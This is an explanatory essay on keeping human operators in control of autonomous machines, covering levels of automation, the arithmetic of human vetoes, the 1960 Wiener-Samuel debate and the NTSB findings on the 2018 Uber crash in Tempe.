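# Keeping human operators in the loop of autonomous physical systems: the cases and the debate

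## Human control of autonomous machines and the two camps

Engineers, psychologists, lawyers and soldiers all ask what a person should do, and can do, once a machine senses its surroundings and acts on them without waiting for instructions. The question arose with autopilots, air-defence batteries and the relays that protect power lines, long before driverless taxis and armed drones made it a public dispute. A person who can step in often makes such a machine safer, as many laws and company policies assume, but that person can also stop the machine when it is right or step in too late.

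People in this debate often confuse two questions. The first is whether a machine performs a given operation better under human supervision, for example whether a car brakes better with a driver watching it. The second is whether humanity keeps the power to direct and stop the machines it depends on. Answering one does not settle the other. Even if every car in a country drove better without a driver, a bad software update installed on all of them could still bring the country to a standstill.

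Engineers call these machines cyber-physical systems. Their computers monitor the physical world through sensors and act on it through actuators, the motors and valves that turn a signal into motion. Khargonekar and Sampath, in *A Framework for Ethics in Cyber-Physical-Human Systems*, include modern aircraft, smart electric grids and connected cars among them. In a car with automatic emergency braking, for example, a radar or camera measures the distance to whatever is ahead, a computer calculates how soon the car would hit it, and an actuator applies the brakes.

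Which of these systems count as autonomous depends on the definition. Rowe, Jeanneret Medina and colleagues describe autonomous systems as ones that may carry out a task without a human's permission, which would include the emergency brake. In *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, Sifakis and Harel (2023) require an autonomous system to perceive, build a model of its situation, choose among goals, plan its actions and manage its own knowledge. A thermostat or a lift does none of this, so they call it merely automated. By their standard, the brake is closer to the thermostat, while a taxi that drives itself across a city could count as autonomous.

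### In, on and out of the loop

Take the braking car and change only the place of the person.

With a human *in the loop*, the computer detects the obstacle, but the car does not brake until the driver approves. This is far too slow to prevent a collision, because at 50 km/h the car travels about 14 metres for every second the driver takes to respond. With a human *on the loop*, the car brakes by itself while the driver watches and can cancel the braking, for instance by pressing the accelerator. With the human *out of the loop*, the car brakes and nobody can approve or stop it in time. There may be no driver, the manufacturer may have disabled the override, or the event may be over in a fraction of a second, before even a driver with a working pedal can intervene.

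The labels apply to individual actions, so more than one can apply to the same car. It may wait for the driver's consent before changing lanes, steer by itself while the driver watches, and fire its airbags before anyone on board is aware of the crash.

Usage varies a little. Pfister (2025), in *Human-Machine Collaboration and Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Cyber-Physical Systems*, uses "in the loop" where people make the decisions at key points and "on the loop" where they supervise and can take control. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a human *over* the loop, who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. A fleet manager in this role can use last month's crash figures to reduce future crashes, but cannot step in to save a particular pedestrian. The same work rates human approval of each decision as the strongest but slowest form of control, and warns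 that it turns into rubber-stamping as the number of decisions grows.

### Supervisory control and the levels of automation

Much of the vocabulary of human control comes from undersea work. In the 1970s divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and engineers wanted remote-controlled vehicles with mechanical arms that could work in murky water over a poor communication link. Steering every joint of an arm by hand over such a link is slow and clumsy, so engineers turned to supervisory control, in which a computer on the machine runs the task for short periods and under limited conditions while a person monitors it, occasionally gives it new instructions, and takes over when something goes wrong.

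For example, the operator of a prototype at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology could store a routine for taking a nut off a bolt. Its arm gripped the nut, gave it half a turn and pulled. If the sensors measured more than a set resistance, the nut was still on and the routine repeated. The operator pressed one button, watched, and could take the control stick or press stop at any moment.

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out a ten-step scale for dividing such work between person and computer. SKYbrary, an online library of aviation safety, still carries a version for air traffic control. A condensed version follows, roughly matched to the three loops.

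| Level | What the computer does | Place of the human |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the human does the whole task | In the loop |
| 2 | Suggests many ways to do the task | In the loop |
| 3 | Ranks those ways or narrows them down | In the loop |
| 4 | Recommends one | In the loop |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the human approves | In the loop |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the human vetoes it within a set time | On the loop |
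| 7 | Acts, and always informs the human | On the loop if the human can still stop the action, otherwise out |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human on request | Usually out of the loop |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if its program calls for it | Out of the loop |
| 10 | Acts without regard to the human | Out of the loop |

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters more than it looks because it reverses what happens when the operator doesn't respond. If the operator is asleep, a level 5 machine does nothing, while a level 6 machine goes ahead. Going ahead is plainly the better default for an emergency brake, but few people would say the same of a missile.

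Sheridan himself came to think that a single number left out too much. In 2000 he, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens split the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each function to a different degree. One car may gather and analyse the information, sound an alarm, and leave the driver to decide and brake. Another may do all four. People casually call both cars "highly automated", but only the second can brake for a driver who has fallen asleep.

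Shneiderman (2020) objects that on the 1978 scale, every step towards automation is a step away from human control. He separates the two and asks designers to seek high levels of both. Antilock brakes fit his model well because the driver decides whether to stop and how hard to brake, while a computer adjusts the pressure on each wheel far faster than a foot could. The model fits less well when the driver's input conflicts with the computer's and only one can take effect.

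The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) observed that automation was creating jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do." In the same year, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the resulting problems the name they still have, the "ironies of automation."

### When a veto reduces errors

Whether a watching human helps is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a machine does the wrong thing in a share *e* of its actions. A person watches and can veto. The person catches a share *d* of the machine's errors, and wrongly overrides a share *f* of the actions that were correct. The error rate of the pair is then

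*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

where *e*(1 − *d*) is what the person fails to catch and (1 − *e*)*f* is what the person adds. Without the person the rate is simply *e*. So the human reduces errors only if

*e* · *d* > (1 − *e*) · *f*

Suppose a human operator catches half of a machine's errors and wrongly overrides 1% of its correct actions. If the machine errs 1% of the time, then over 10,000 actions the operator catches 50 of its 100 errors but spoils 99 of its 9,900 correct actions. This raises the total from 100 errors to 149, an error rate of 1.49%. If the machine errs 10% of the time, the same operator catches 500 of its 1,000 errors and spoils 90 of its 9,000 correct actions, which lowers the error rate to 5.9%. The break-even point is a machine that errs about 2% of the time. Below that rate, the operator does more harm than good even without becoming less careful, if all errors count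 the same.

A missed machine error and a wrong override rarely do equal harm. Suppose a missed error does 100 times as much harm as a wrong override, which counts as one unit. The machine that errs 1% of the time then causes an expected harm of 1 per action on its own. Adding the person lowers this to about 0.51, even though the total number of errors rises. At these error rates, the person reduces expected harm once a missed error does more than roughly twice the harm of a wrong override. This is the best argument for keeping an operator on a very reliable machine whose rare failures are terrible.

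A wrong override can also do more harm than a machine error that the operator fails to correct. If a car brakes for a shadow and the driver doesn't intervene, the result may be only a needless stop, but a driver who presses the accelerator when the car was right to brake could cause a crash.

These numbers are illustrative, not measured. They assume that every action is either right or wrong, that a person who catches an error then does the right thing, and that *d* and *f* stay the same when the machine changes. The last assumption is the weakest. Pfister reports a study by Morando and colleagues in which owners of cars with automated driving looked at the road less, and steered less, immediately after they switched it on. Researchers call this automation complacency, a decline in watchfulness over a machine that is usually right. If it cuts the person's catch rate from 50% to 20% on the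 machine that errs 1% of the time, the error rate climbs to 1.79%. Expected harm rises from about 0.51 to about 0.81, so most of that benefit is lost too. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists further ways in which automation can weaken oversight by a human who has the final decision, including over-reliance, fading skills and a poorer grasp of the situation.

Better displays may not fix this. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 test items on which an AI system had low confidence. The system had answered 46 of them correctly and 76 incorrectly. When people saw the system's two leading answers, their accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9% on the items the system had right. On the items it had wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. Roughly, the help lowered *f* but did not clearly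 raise *d*. Answering test items is very different from watching a machine in motion, so the finding is only a hint, but it is discouraging because the operator is there to catch errors.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes more direct ways to help overseers catch machine errors. Overseers should train on cases where the machine is known to be wrong, and overriding it should not hurt their careers in workplaces that measure throughput. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which grew out of a research seminar on human oversight, says that effective oversight has to reduce the risks that human intervention introduces as well as those of the AI system.

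A veto also has no effect if it arrives too late. Sifakis and Harel put the cycle in which a self-driving car perceives, decides and acts at around a tenth of a second, during which a car at 50 km/h moves 1.4 metres. A person who takes a second or more to react falls ten or more cycles behind. If half of all vetoes, right or wrong, come too late, the human has half the effect. With the machine that errs 10% of the time, the pair's error rate then falls only to about 8%. Lateness probably affects correct vetoes more than wrong ones, because real emergencies tend to leave the least time, while a nervous operator may have plenty of time to wrongly stop a slow, harmless manoeuvre.

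For this reason, Sifakis and Harel call level 3 on the car industry's scale of driving automation, where the autopilot drives and a human stands by to take over, "a very risky idea." When the car alerts the human to take over, the human must have enough information and time to understand what is happening. If the human overrides the autopilot without an alert, the resulting situation must be one that a human can control immediately.

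### Sifakis's test

In *Can We Trust Autonomous Systems?*, Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist in Grenoble and a winner of the 2007 Turing Award, decides which tasks to hand over by weighing the trustworthiness a system can achieve at a task against the task's criticality. SciLogs' *Can We Trust Autonomous Systems and Seeing the Classics*, a report of the lecture as he gave it in 2019, defines trustworthiness as the system's ability to behave as expected despite mishaps, and criticality as the severity of an error's impact.

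A robot vacuum cleaner that misses a corner is acceptable because the mistake does little harm. A simple automated system can also be acceptable in a dangerous job if engineers can show that it is reliable enough. For complex and critical tasks, Sifakis adds the requirement that the system be able to work in harmony with human operators. The system's reliability and the task's criticality correspond loosely to the error rate and the harm from a missed error in the veto calculation, but Sifakis uses them to ask whether the machine should have the job at all.

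In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) puts the required failure rate for safety-critical tasks at around 10⁻⁸ per hour of operation, and says that AI components cannot currently achieve it. That is one failure in 100 million hours, or more than 11,000 years of continuous operation for one machine. A million cars each driving an hour a day would have one failure every hundred days.

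Part of his complaint is about proof. Testing can reveal defects but cannot show that none remain, and engineers cannot inspect a neural network line by line as they can ordinary software. Nor can they assume that a system which copes with a hard case will cope with an easy one. According to Sifakis, experiments in simulation show that AI driving systems lack this sort of consistency: a car that gets through a complicated junction may fail at a simpler one. (This is awkward for operators too, who would like to know when to pay attention.)

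In the 2019 lecture he mocked manufacturers who offer a hundred million miles without an accident as proof of safety. His criticism is consistent with the statistics. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that distance takes about 3.3 million hours. By a standard statistical rule, that many hours without a failure shows with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 9 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, a limit some ninety times the rate he wants.

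Human drivers do not meet Sifakis's standard. American roads have in recent years had a little over one death per hundred million miles, which at the same average speed is more than thirty times his figure, and that counts only the failures that killed someone. People who compare an autonomous car with the driver it replaces can therefore accept it much sooner than people who compare it with an airliner. Driverless taxis already carry paying passengers, so some regulators have evidently accepted a lower standard than Sifakis's.

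According to SciLogs, he said that the public forgives a serious accident less readily when an autonomous system caused it than when a human did. A reader who commented on the report was puzzled that his slide placed the "Trusted Human" at rather low trustworthiness. If the reader read the slide correctly, it fairly describes how societies behave. They give grave tasks to people who would fail any engineering standard, partly because they can hold them accountable afterwards.

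### Optimists and alarmists

Here, a techno-optimist expects wider machine autonomy to bring net gains in safety and welfare, while an alarmist expects it to bring grave danger, perhaps to civilisation. Some people call themselves techno-optimists, including the investor Marc Andreessen, who published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in 2023. "Alarmist" is usually a label used by opponents. The press likes the contest between the two camps. Fortune's *Forget the naysayers robots pose no threat to humanity these experts say* (2015), for example, presented five people who thought the worries were overblown and hoped that "the optimists" would be able to say they had told everyone so.

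It would be convenient if optimists wanted the operator out and alarmists wanted the operator in. They divide along another line as well.

| | Relies on the human operator | Does not rely on the human operator |
|---|---|---|
| **Techno-optimist** | Is calm because people will stay in charge | Wants operators removed because people err |
| **Alarmist** | Demands a human in the loop | Calls that human an illusion |

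Some optimists want to remove human operators, an easy case to make on the road, where people drink, text and fall asleep. Others see no loss of control to worry about. Both views appear in a Pew Research Center (2023) collection of expert opinion about the year 2035, though its subject was digital life in general rather than machine operators. Lia DiBello said that technology has always freed people for higher-order decisions by taking over the mundane ones. Gillian Hadfield expected powerful machines to be built to reflect democratic principles. Marcus Foth, by contrast, thought it "absolutely a good thing" if the humans now in control lost control of decision-making, given the state in which they have left the planet. His reasoning is similar to the case for replacing human drivers, though he was talking more about rulers.

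Among the alarmed, campaigners against autonomous weapons are the clearest advocates of keeping a human in the loop. In a 2012 report for Human Rights Watch, Bonnie Docherty sorted weapons by whether a person was in, on or out of the loop, and called for a ban on fully autonomous ones. Others think people have already lost control, in which case requiring one more human approval would not help much. David Barnhizer told Pew Research Center that technologists, governments and armies are running an experiment over which they have "virtually no control and no real understanding."

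The optimist who would remove the operator and the alarmist who calls the operator's control an illusion both think that *d* is small, or that the veto comes too late. They disagree about how often the machine will fail without an operator and how bad the failures will be, so the optimist would run the machine without one and the alarmist would rather not build it. The two who rely on the operator both believe that a person with a veto will notice the right things in time. That belief can be tested one machine at a time, while the larger claims about civilisation are much harder to test.

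Many people, including Sifakis, fit none of the four boxes. He doubts that today's AI is reliable enough for critical work, which sounds like alarm, but he and Harel reject the idea that computers will plot to take over human societies. They worry about software replacing "responsible and accountable human operators" in critical decisions on a massive scale. They also think it very risky to leave a driver supervising an autopilot. They want to limit the ambition for total autonomy and find a division of labour that gives the human a job a human can do.

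## The 1960 exchange between Norbert Wiener and Arthur Samuel

In December 1959 Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave a lecture in Chicago on the risk that a person's veto over a machine may come too late. Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The journal *Science* printed a version of the lecture the following May. In September 1960 it published a reply, subtitled "A Refutation", by Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer who had written the checkers program that was Wiener's best evidence.

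### Wiener's argument

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, rejected an idea he attributed to the man in the street, that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody put into it. He also rejected the reassuring conclusion people drew from it, that a machine must always remain subject to its makers, who can step in and change its course whenever they like.

Wiener started with machines that learn. The simplest game-playing machine gives fixed weights to factors such as the number of pieces and their mobility, then plays the move with the highest score. An opponent who finds a trick that beats it can use that trick every time. A learning machine also reviews past games and shifts its weights towards those associated with winning. Wiener reported that such machines were clearly better at checkers than their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training.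 He concluded that they escape "from the completely effective control of the man who has made them."

Wiener then granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but argued that they can't stop a machine if they understand it only after it has finished its task. He gave the example of a driver who sees a wall but has already hit it by the time he reacts.

A working off switch doesn't solve this, because the operator also has to know when to use it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he cannot feel where his limbs are. He also cited the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and then cannot make it stop. Wiener pointed out that if the boy had needed to look up the right spell in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it. Similarly,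 a factory owner who programmed his plant for maximum production might go bankrupt from making unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped six months earlier.

The last step concerned the purpose people give a machine. In W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, a man wishes on a talisman for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in factory machinery. Wiener feared something similar from a learning machine that decided when to launch weapons. Nobody could train it on real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from a war game. If the rules for winning the game did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win by those rules and destroy the country.

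Wiener concluded that if people use a machine that acts too fast and too irrevocably for them to intervene, they had better be sure its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it." The danger he had in mind requires both a badly stated purpose and an inability to intervene. A badly stated purpose does limited harm if someone can stop the machine early, and nobody needs to stop a machine that is doing exactly what they want.

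### What the checkers program did

According to IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve*, the IBM 701, on which Samuel developed the program, had too little memory to play out every possible consequence of a move. The program instead looked a limited number of moves ahead and scored the positions it reached.

In *God and Golem, Inc.*, a book he finished in 1963, Wiener used made-up weights to show how learning changes a game-playing machine. Suppose the machine weights command of the board, mobility and number of pieces in the ratio 10:3:2. One move gains a point of command. Another gains a point of mobility and two pieces. The first scores 10 and the second scores 3 + 4 = 7, so the machine plays the first. If learning shifts the weights to 9:4:4, the scores become 9 and 4 + 8 = 12, and the machine plays the second. A programmer can write the rule for adjusting the weights without knowing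 what weights it will produce.

In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) gave his program the rules, a sense of direction, and a list of features that might matter. The list was incomplete and partly redundant, and did not specify how much each feature mattered or even whether it was good or bad. After 8 or 10 hours of playing time, slightly less than in Wiener's account, the program could play better than the person who wrote it. It also stored positions it met often, which let it search deeper when they came up again, and practised against a fixed copy of itself.

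The program's success against Samuel was less impressive than it sounds, because by his own account he was no checkers expert. Wiener acknowledged that Samuel started beating the program again after some instruction and practice. Years later, Samuel reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* that a much improved version still could not outplay the masters, though programs have long since surpassed them.

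Samuel could cite the program because it followed his instructions completely, changing its weights only under his rules and in pursuit of his goal. Wiener could also cite it, because Samuel had not foreseen how it would play. Wiener argued in the later book that if Samuel had foreseen this, he should have had no difficulty in beating the program.

### Samuel's refutation

Samuel denied that a machine has any will. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and "does not work by magic." He then repeated, almost word for word, the maxim that Wiener had attacked, writing that nothing comes out of a machine that has not been put in, apart from the occasional malfunction.

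Samuel concluded that any intentions a machine seems to have are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them under rules the programmer laid down. If his checkers program gives up a piece to set a trap, for example, Samuel may not have foreseen the trap, but the aim of winning is still his. He argued that the machine can do none of this until someone has instructed it how to proceed, and that anyone who disagrees must either believe in magic or believe that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

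Like Samuel, Burck (1964), in *Will the Computer Outwit Man*, an article in Fortune, described a computer's conclusions as the logical consequences of its data and program. Samuel did not change his mind. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man." Samuel (1981), in draft comments on an earlier paper of Wiener's, attributed the later warnings to an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation. He thought Wiener's followers were blaming the computer for human failings. He readily admitted that computers could by then do far more than Wiener had expected in the early 1950s, but this did not affect his argument that a machine has no will, however capable it is.

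### Where the reply hits and where it misses

Wiener had partly invited this answer. His article cited Samuel Butler, the Victorian writer who predicted that machines might take control of mankind. It also compared machines with slaves, whom a master wants to be both intelligent and subservient. Wiener thought that complete intelligence and complete subservience were incompatible, so better machines would bring Butler's catastrophe nearer. He also cited the genie from the *Arabian Nights* who vows to kill whoever frees him. Wiener offered this as a tale of literal-minded magic, which is a strange reading, because the genie wants to kill the fisherman and isn't taking anyone's wish too literally.

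Samuel has a good case against this part of Wiener's article, and his checkers program supports it. The program learned to play better than Samuel did, but it still played to win, as he had programmed it to.

Wiener's argument about speed and misstated purpose does not need a rebellious machine, however. A human servant sent to fetch £200 would presumably understand that he should not kill the son to get it, but the talisman lacks that understanding and delivers the money. A machine that does only what its programmer specified, as Samuel insists all machines do, would lack it too, so Samuel's premise supports Wiener here. In 1952 Wiener had written, in a line that fits the bottle factory well, that machines threaten people not through an independent will but as "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings." Samuel quoted that line in 1981 and said that it was still valid.

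Samuel's maxim that nothing comes out which has not been put in can mean two things. One is that everything a machine does follows from its program and data. This is true of his checkers program, but it is not reassuring. All of Euclid's theorems follow from his axioms, and people still had to work to find them. The other is that the people who supplied the program and data know what will come out. That would be reassuring, but the checkers program is a counterexample. An article in a 1977 anthology from the computer magazine Creative Computing similarly objected that a programmer who can write general rules for a learning machine cannot necessarily grasp their consequences after millions of operations.

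The programmer is not the only person whose input shapes a machine's behavior. Wiener noted that a checkers machine that learns from its games picks up part of its style from its opponents, and the programmer may never have met them.

Samuel's exception for malfunctions is also a large one outside board games. A rare fault in a checkers program loses someone a game, but Sifakis worries about rare faults in safety-critical systems. Samuel's choice between magic and a mechanical mankind also leaves out the most important possibility here, a machine that has no will, works exactly as instructed, and does its damage before anyone can stop it.

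The two men agreed more about responsibility. *God and Golem, Inc.* warns against handing a dangerous decision to a machine to avoid answering for it. Wiener expected the official who pushes the button in an atomic war to ease his conscience this way. Samuel's principle attributes the machine's intentions to people, so the official would have no excuse. But the principle does not specify which people, and a large project may have hundreds of programmers.

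Later writers have mostly returned to the dispute over whether machines can have a will of their own. Bill Joy's view is closer to Wiener's, while Steven Pinker and Marc Andreessen are closer to Samuel.

### Slow checks and safeguards set in advance

Samuel's checkers program supports only the first step of Wiener's argument, that a machine can surprise its maker. It doesn't show that a machine will pursue something its maker didn't want or act too fast for him to intervene, because everyone agrees on what it means to win at checkers, losing hurts nobody, and a person can take a long time over a move.

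A machine's speed makes a human check ineffective when the person needs longer to notice a problem, understand it and act than the harm takes to become irreversible. An operator may have hours to intervene even if the computer does millions of calculations a second, provided the thing it controls changes slowly.

Wiener's bottle factory is an example of this. Suppose the factory makes 100,000 bottles a day and sells 60,000. After 180 days the owner has 7.2 million unsold bottles. If he had counted his stock once a month, he would have found the problem at 1.2 million. He goes bankrupt because he doesn't check his stock, not because he reacts too slowly, and a monthly count would have been enough to prevent it.

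The owner could also have set the factory in advance to stop automatically once the warehouse held a million bottles. The apprentice could have ordered twenty buckets of water. Even in the example of the car and the wall, an automatic emergency brake can now act faster than the driver. The remedy for a slow human in that case is another machine, although people usually take a different lesson from Wiener.

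Wiener considered such safeguards in the later book, giving the example of a pump designed to empty itself instead of exploding if it breaks down. He thought this "failsafe" approach was useful against dangers that engineers already understood, but of very little value against those nobody had recognised.

That objection is strong against specific safeguards like the pump's but weaker against general ones. A cap on how much a machine can produce, or a timer that shuts it down every hour unless someone renews its permission, can limit harms that the designer never imagined. The apprentice could ask for twenty buckets without foreseeing a flood. But the cap has to be low enough to limit the harm, and the machine has to be able to stop safely at any point, as a broom can but an aircraft in flight cannot.

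Wiener still wanted a manual override. He wrote that he would hate to ride in the first trial of an automatically controlled car without a handle for taking over if it headed for a tree. This is hard to reconcile with his 1960 example of a driver who hits the wall before he can react, unless the car gives its passenger enough warning. Without that warning, the handle makes the ride feel safer but not actually safer, and under the veto condition a nervous passenger could even make things worse by using it.

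### Which later machines fit

Wiener's premise about speed fits some missile defences and the relays that protect power lines, which have to act before a person could weigh the decision. It fits poorly where the machine can safely wait, as a driverless taxi can when it has stopped at the roadside and requested advice from a remote assistant. His premise about purpose fits best where engineers train a machine to raise a score that stands in for something they can't specify, such as considerate driving.

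Samuel's premise fits conventional flight-control software and protective relays, because engineers wrote their rules and investigators can usually trace an action to one of them. It fits a neural network trained on driving data only in the weaker sense. The network's output follows from its program and data, but nobody wrote the rule it applied at a given junction, and its makers may not be able to find that rule afterwards. A protective relay fits both Samuel's premise and Wiener's, since it does only what an engineer set it to do and acts before anyone in the control room could intervene.

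## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe and the human as backup

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to catch the software's mistakes. She was a human on the loop, able to take control at once by braking, steering or accelerating. She took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact.

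The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates transport accidents but does not assign legal blame. The report draws on the car's sensor logs and video of the operator.

### The last six seconds

Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) when the radar first detected Herzberg, about 107 metres ahead.

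| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Has not detected Herzberg | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects her; classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Lidar detects an unknown object; predicts it will stay still | Looking down |
| 4.2 | Vehicle; predicts it will stay still | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Vehicle; predicts it will drive along the next lane | Looking down |
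| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Bicycle; predicts it will stay still | Looking down |
| 2.5 | Bicycle; predicts it will travel along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle in the car's path; too late to steer around it; a one-second delay on braking begins | Looking down |
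| About 1.0 | Delay continues | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Delay ends; an alert sounds; plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Takes the wheel, at 39 mph |
| 0.7 after impact | | Brakes |

Software has to compare an object's current position with its earlier ones to predict that it is moving sideways. Uber's software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the object's classification, so it repeatedly treated Herzberg as a new object with no history. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross the road outside a crosswalk, but only by tracking someone it consistently classified as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

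Uber deliberately delayed hard braking because its engineers worried about false alarms, in which the car would brake violently for nothing. When avoiding a collision would take braking harder than about 0.7 g, the software waited a second while it checked the hazard. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but no alert sounded to prompt her. If the braking Uber allowed could still prevent the crash after the wait, the car braked. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, rather than braking hard to make the collision less severe.

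Without that last rule, the car would have been moving much more slowly at impact. By simple arithmetic, braking at 0.7 g from 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 18, if the brakes had reached that force at once. Uber also limited how abruptly braking could build up, so the real gain would have been smaller. In terms of the veto calculation, Uber accepted more missed hazards in return for fewer false alarms and relied on the operator to catch the misses, but in this case the alert gave her only a fifth of a second to react.

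The Volvo had its own forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both of which could detect pedestrians. Uber's system switched both off whenever it was driving, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. Even with no action from the driver, the simulated car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulations assumed perfect sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British testing centre, restaged the crash with a dummy on a closed course and found that the standard car stopped in time or slowed significantly.

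### What the board and the courts decided

The operator's phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the console, where she had placed a phone. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data show that she had not. ABC15, a Phoenix television station, reports that she told police Herzberg "came out of nowhere". The NTSB found that she would have had a clear view of Herzberg from the moment the radar detected her, and that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond.

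The board named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing factors. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak supervision of testing. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division, and its head of operations also served as safety manager despite having no experience in that role. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. The unit still caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018.

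Uber had also moved from two operators per car to one in the autumn of 2017. Until then, a second operator had sat beside the driver and logged unusual events on a laptop. Giving the driver that job as well, with a simpler tablet, let Uber put more cars on the road. Fortune (2019) noted that other companies, including General Motors' Cruise, used two operators per car.

Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber. They charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide, which carried at least a year in prison. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as Newsday (2023) reported. Under the plea agreement, the court would reclassify the offence as a misdemeanor if she completed probation.

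### Why watching fails

Lisanne Bainbridge had described this kind of job in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which was mostly about industrial plants. The paper begins with designers who consider the human operator unreliable and try to replace that person with automation. They leave the operator the tasks they couldn't automate. They also ask the operator to monitor the machine and take over when it fails, although they installed the machine because it does the work better than the operator.

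The first problem with monitoring is that attention fades when little happens. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer step around a blank dial for two hours and report its occasional double steps. They missed about 16% in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second. Bainbridge concluded that even highly motivated people can't watch an uneventful display effectively for more than about half an hour. The usual remedy is an alarm, but someone then has to notice if the alarm fails.

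Reliable automation makes this worse because people learn that they can safely look away. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, people monitored an automated system while doing two other tasks by hand. They detected about a third of its failures when its reliability stayed constant and about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. They did very well when monitoring was their only task, so Uber's decision to give one person two jobs looks particularly unwise.

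An operator who does look up still has to work out what is going on. Someone who has not been controlling a process lacks the situation awareness to take over and needs time to rebuild it, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. Vasquez had about one second, while the plant operators Bainbridge described would arrive a quarter to half an hour before taking over to get a feel for the process.

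Bainbridge also pointed out that experienced operators who have only been watching may have lost their skills, and will have to take over when something has gone wrong and the job is unusually hard. The first people to supervise an automated plant had learned by running it manually, but their successors would not have. She suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. She found it ironic that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

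Complacency explains the Tempe operator's distraction better than fading skill or the difficulty of sustaining attention. The NTSB ruled out a lack of driving experience or of knowledge of the system, so fading skill probably did not matter much. Vasquez had put on a television show, whereas Mackworth's volunteers were trying to pay attention. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and on the previous lap she had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road without incident. The board called her distraction deliberate but also "a typical effect of automation complacency", and both descriptions seem fair.

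### How long a takeover takes

Earlier in the same trip, about 19 minutes before the impact, an alert warned Vasquez that the software was about to disengage, and she took control three seconds later. A similar alert three seconds before the car reached Herzberg might have let her swerve or at least slow down.

Simulator studies suggest that three seconds is fairly typical. A 2019 review of 129 studies by Bo Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to take over. They responded faster when the situation was urgent and more slowly when they were holding a phone or doing another task that occupied their eyes.

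Some drivers take much longer than average to take over from an automated car. In a study published in 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton had 26 people ride in a simulated car that drove itself at 70 mph and asked them from time to time to take over. Nothing dangerous was happening, so they could take as long as they liked. The median time was about 4.6 seconds for people who had been watching the road and about 6.1 for people who had been reading, but the slowest person took nearly 26 seconds. These times are weak evidence of how quickly people would respond in an emergency, but a designer who allows only for the average driver will leave many people without enough time.

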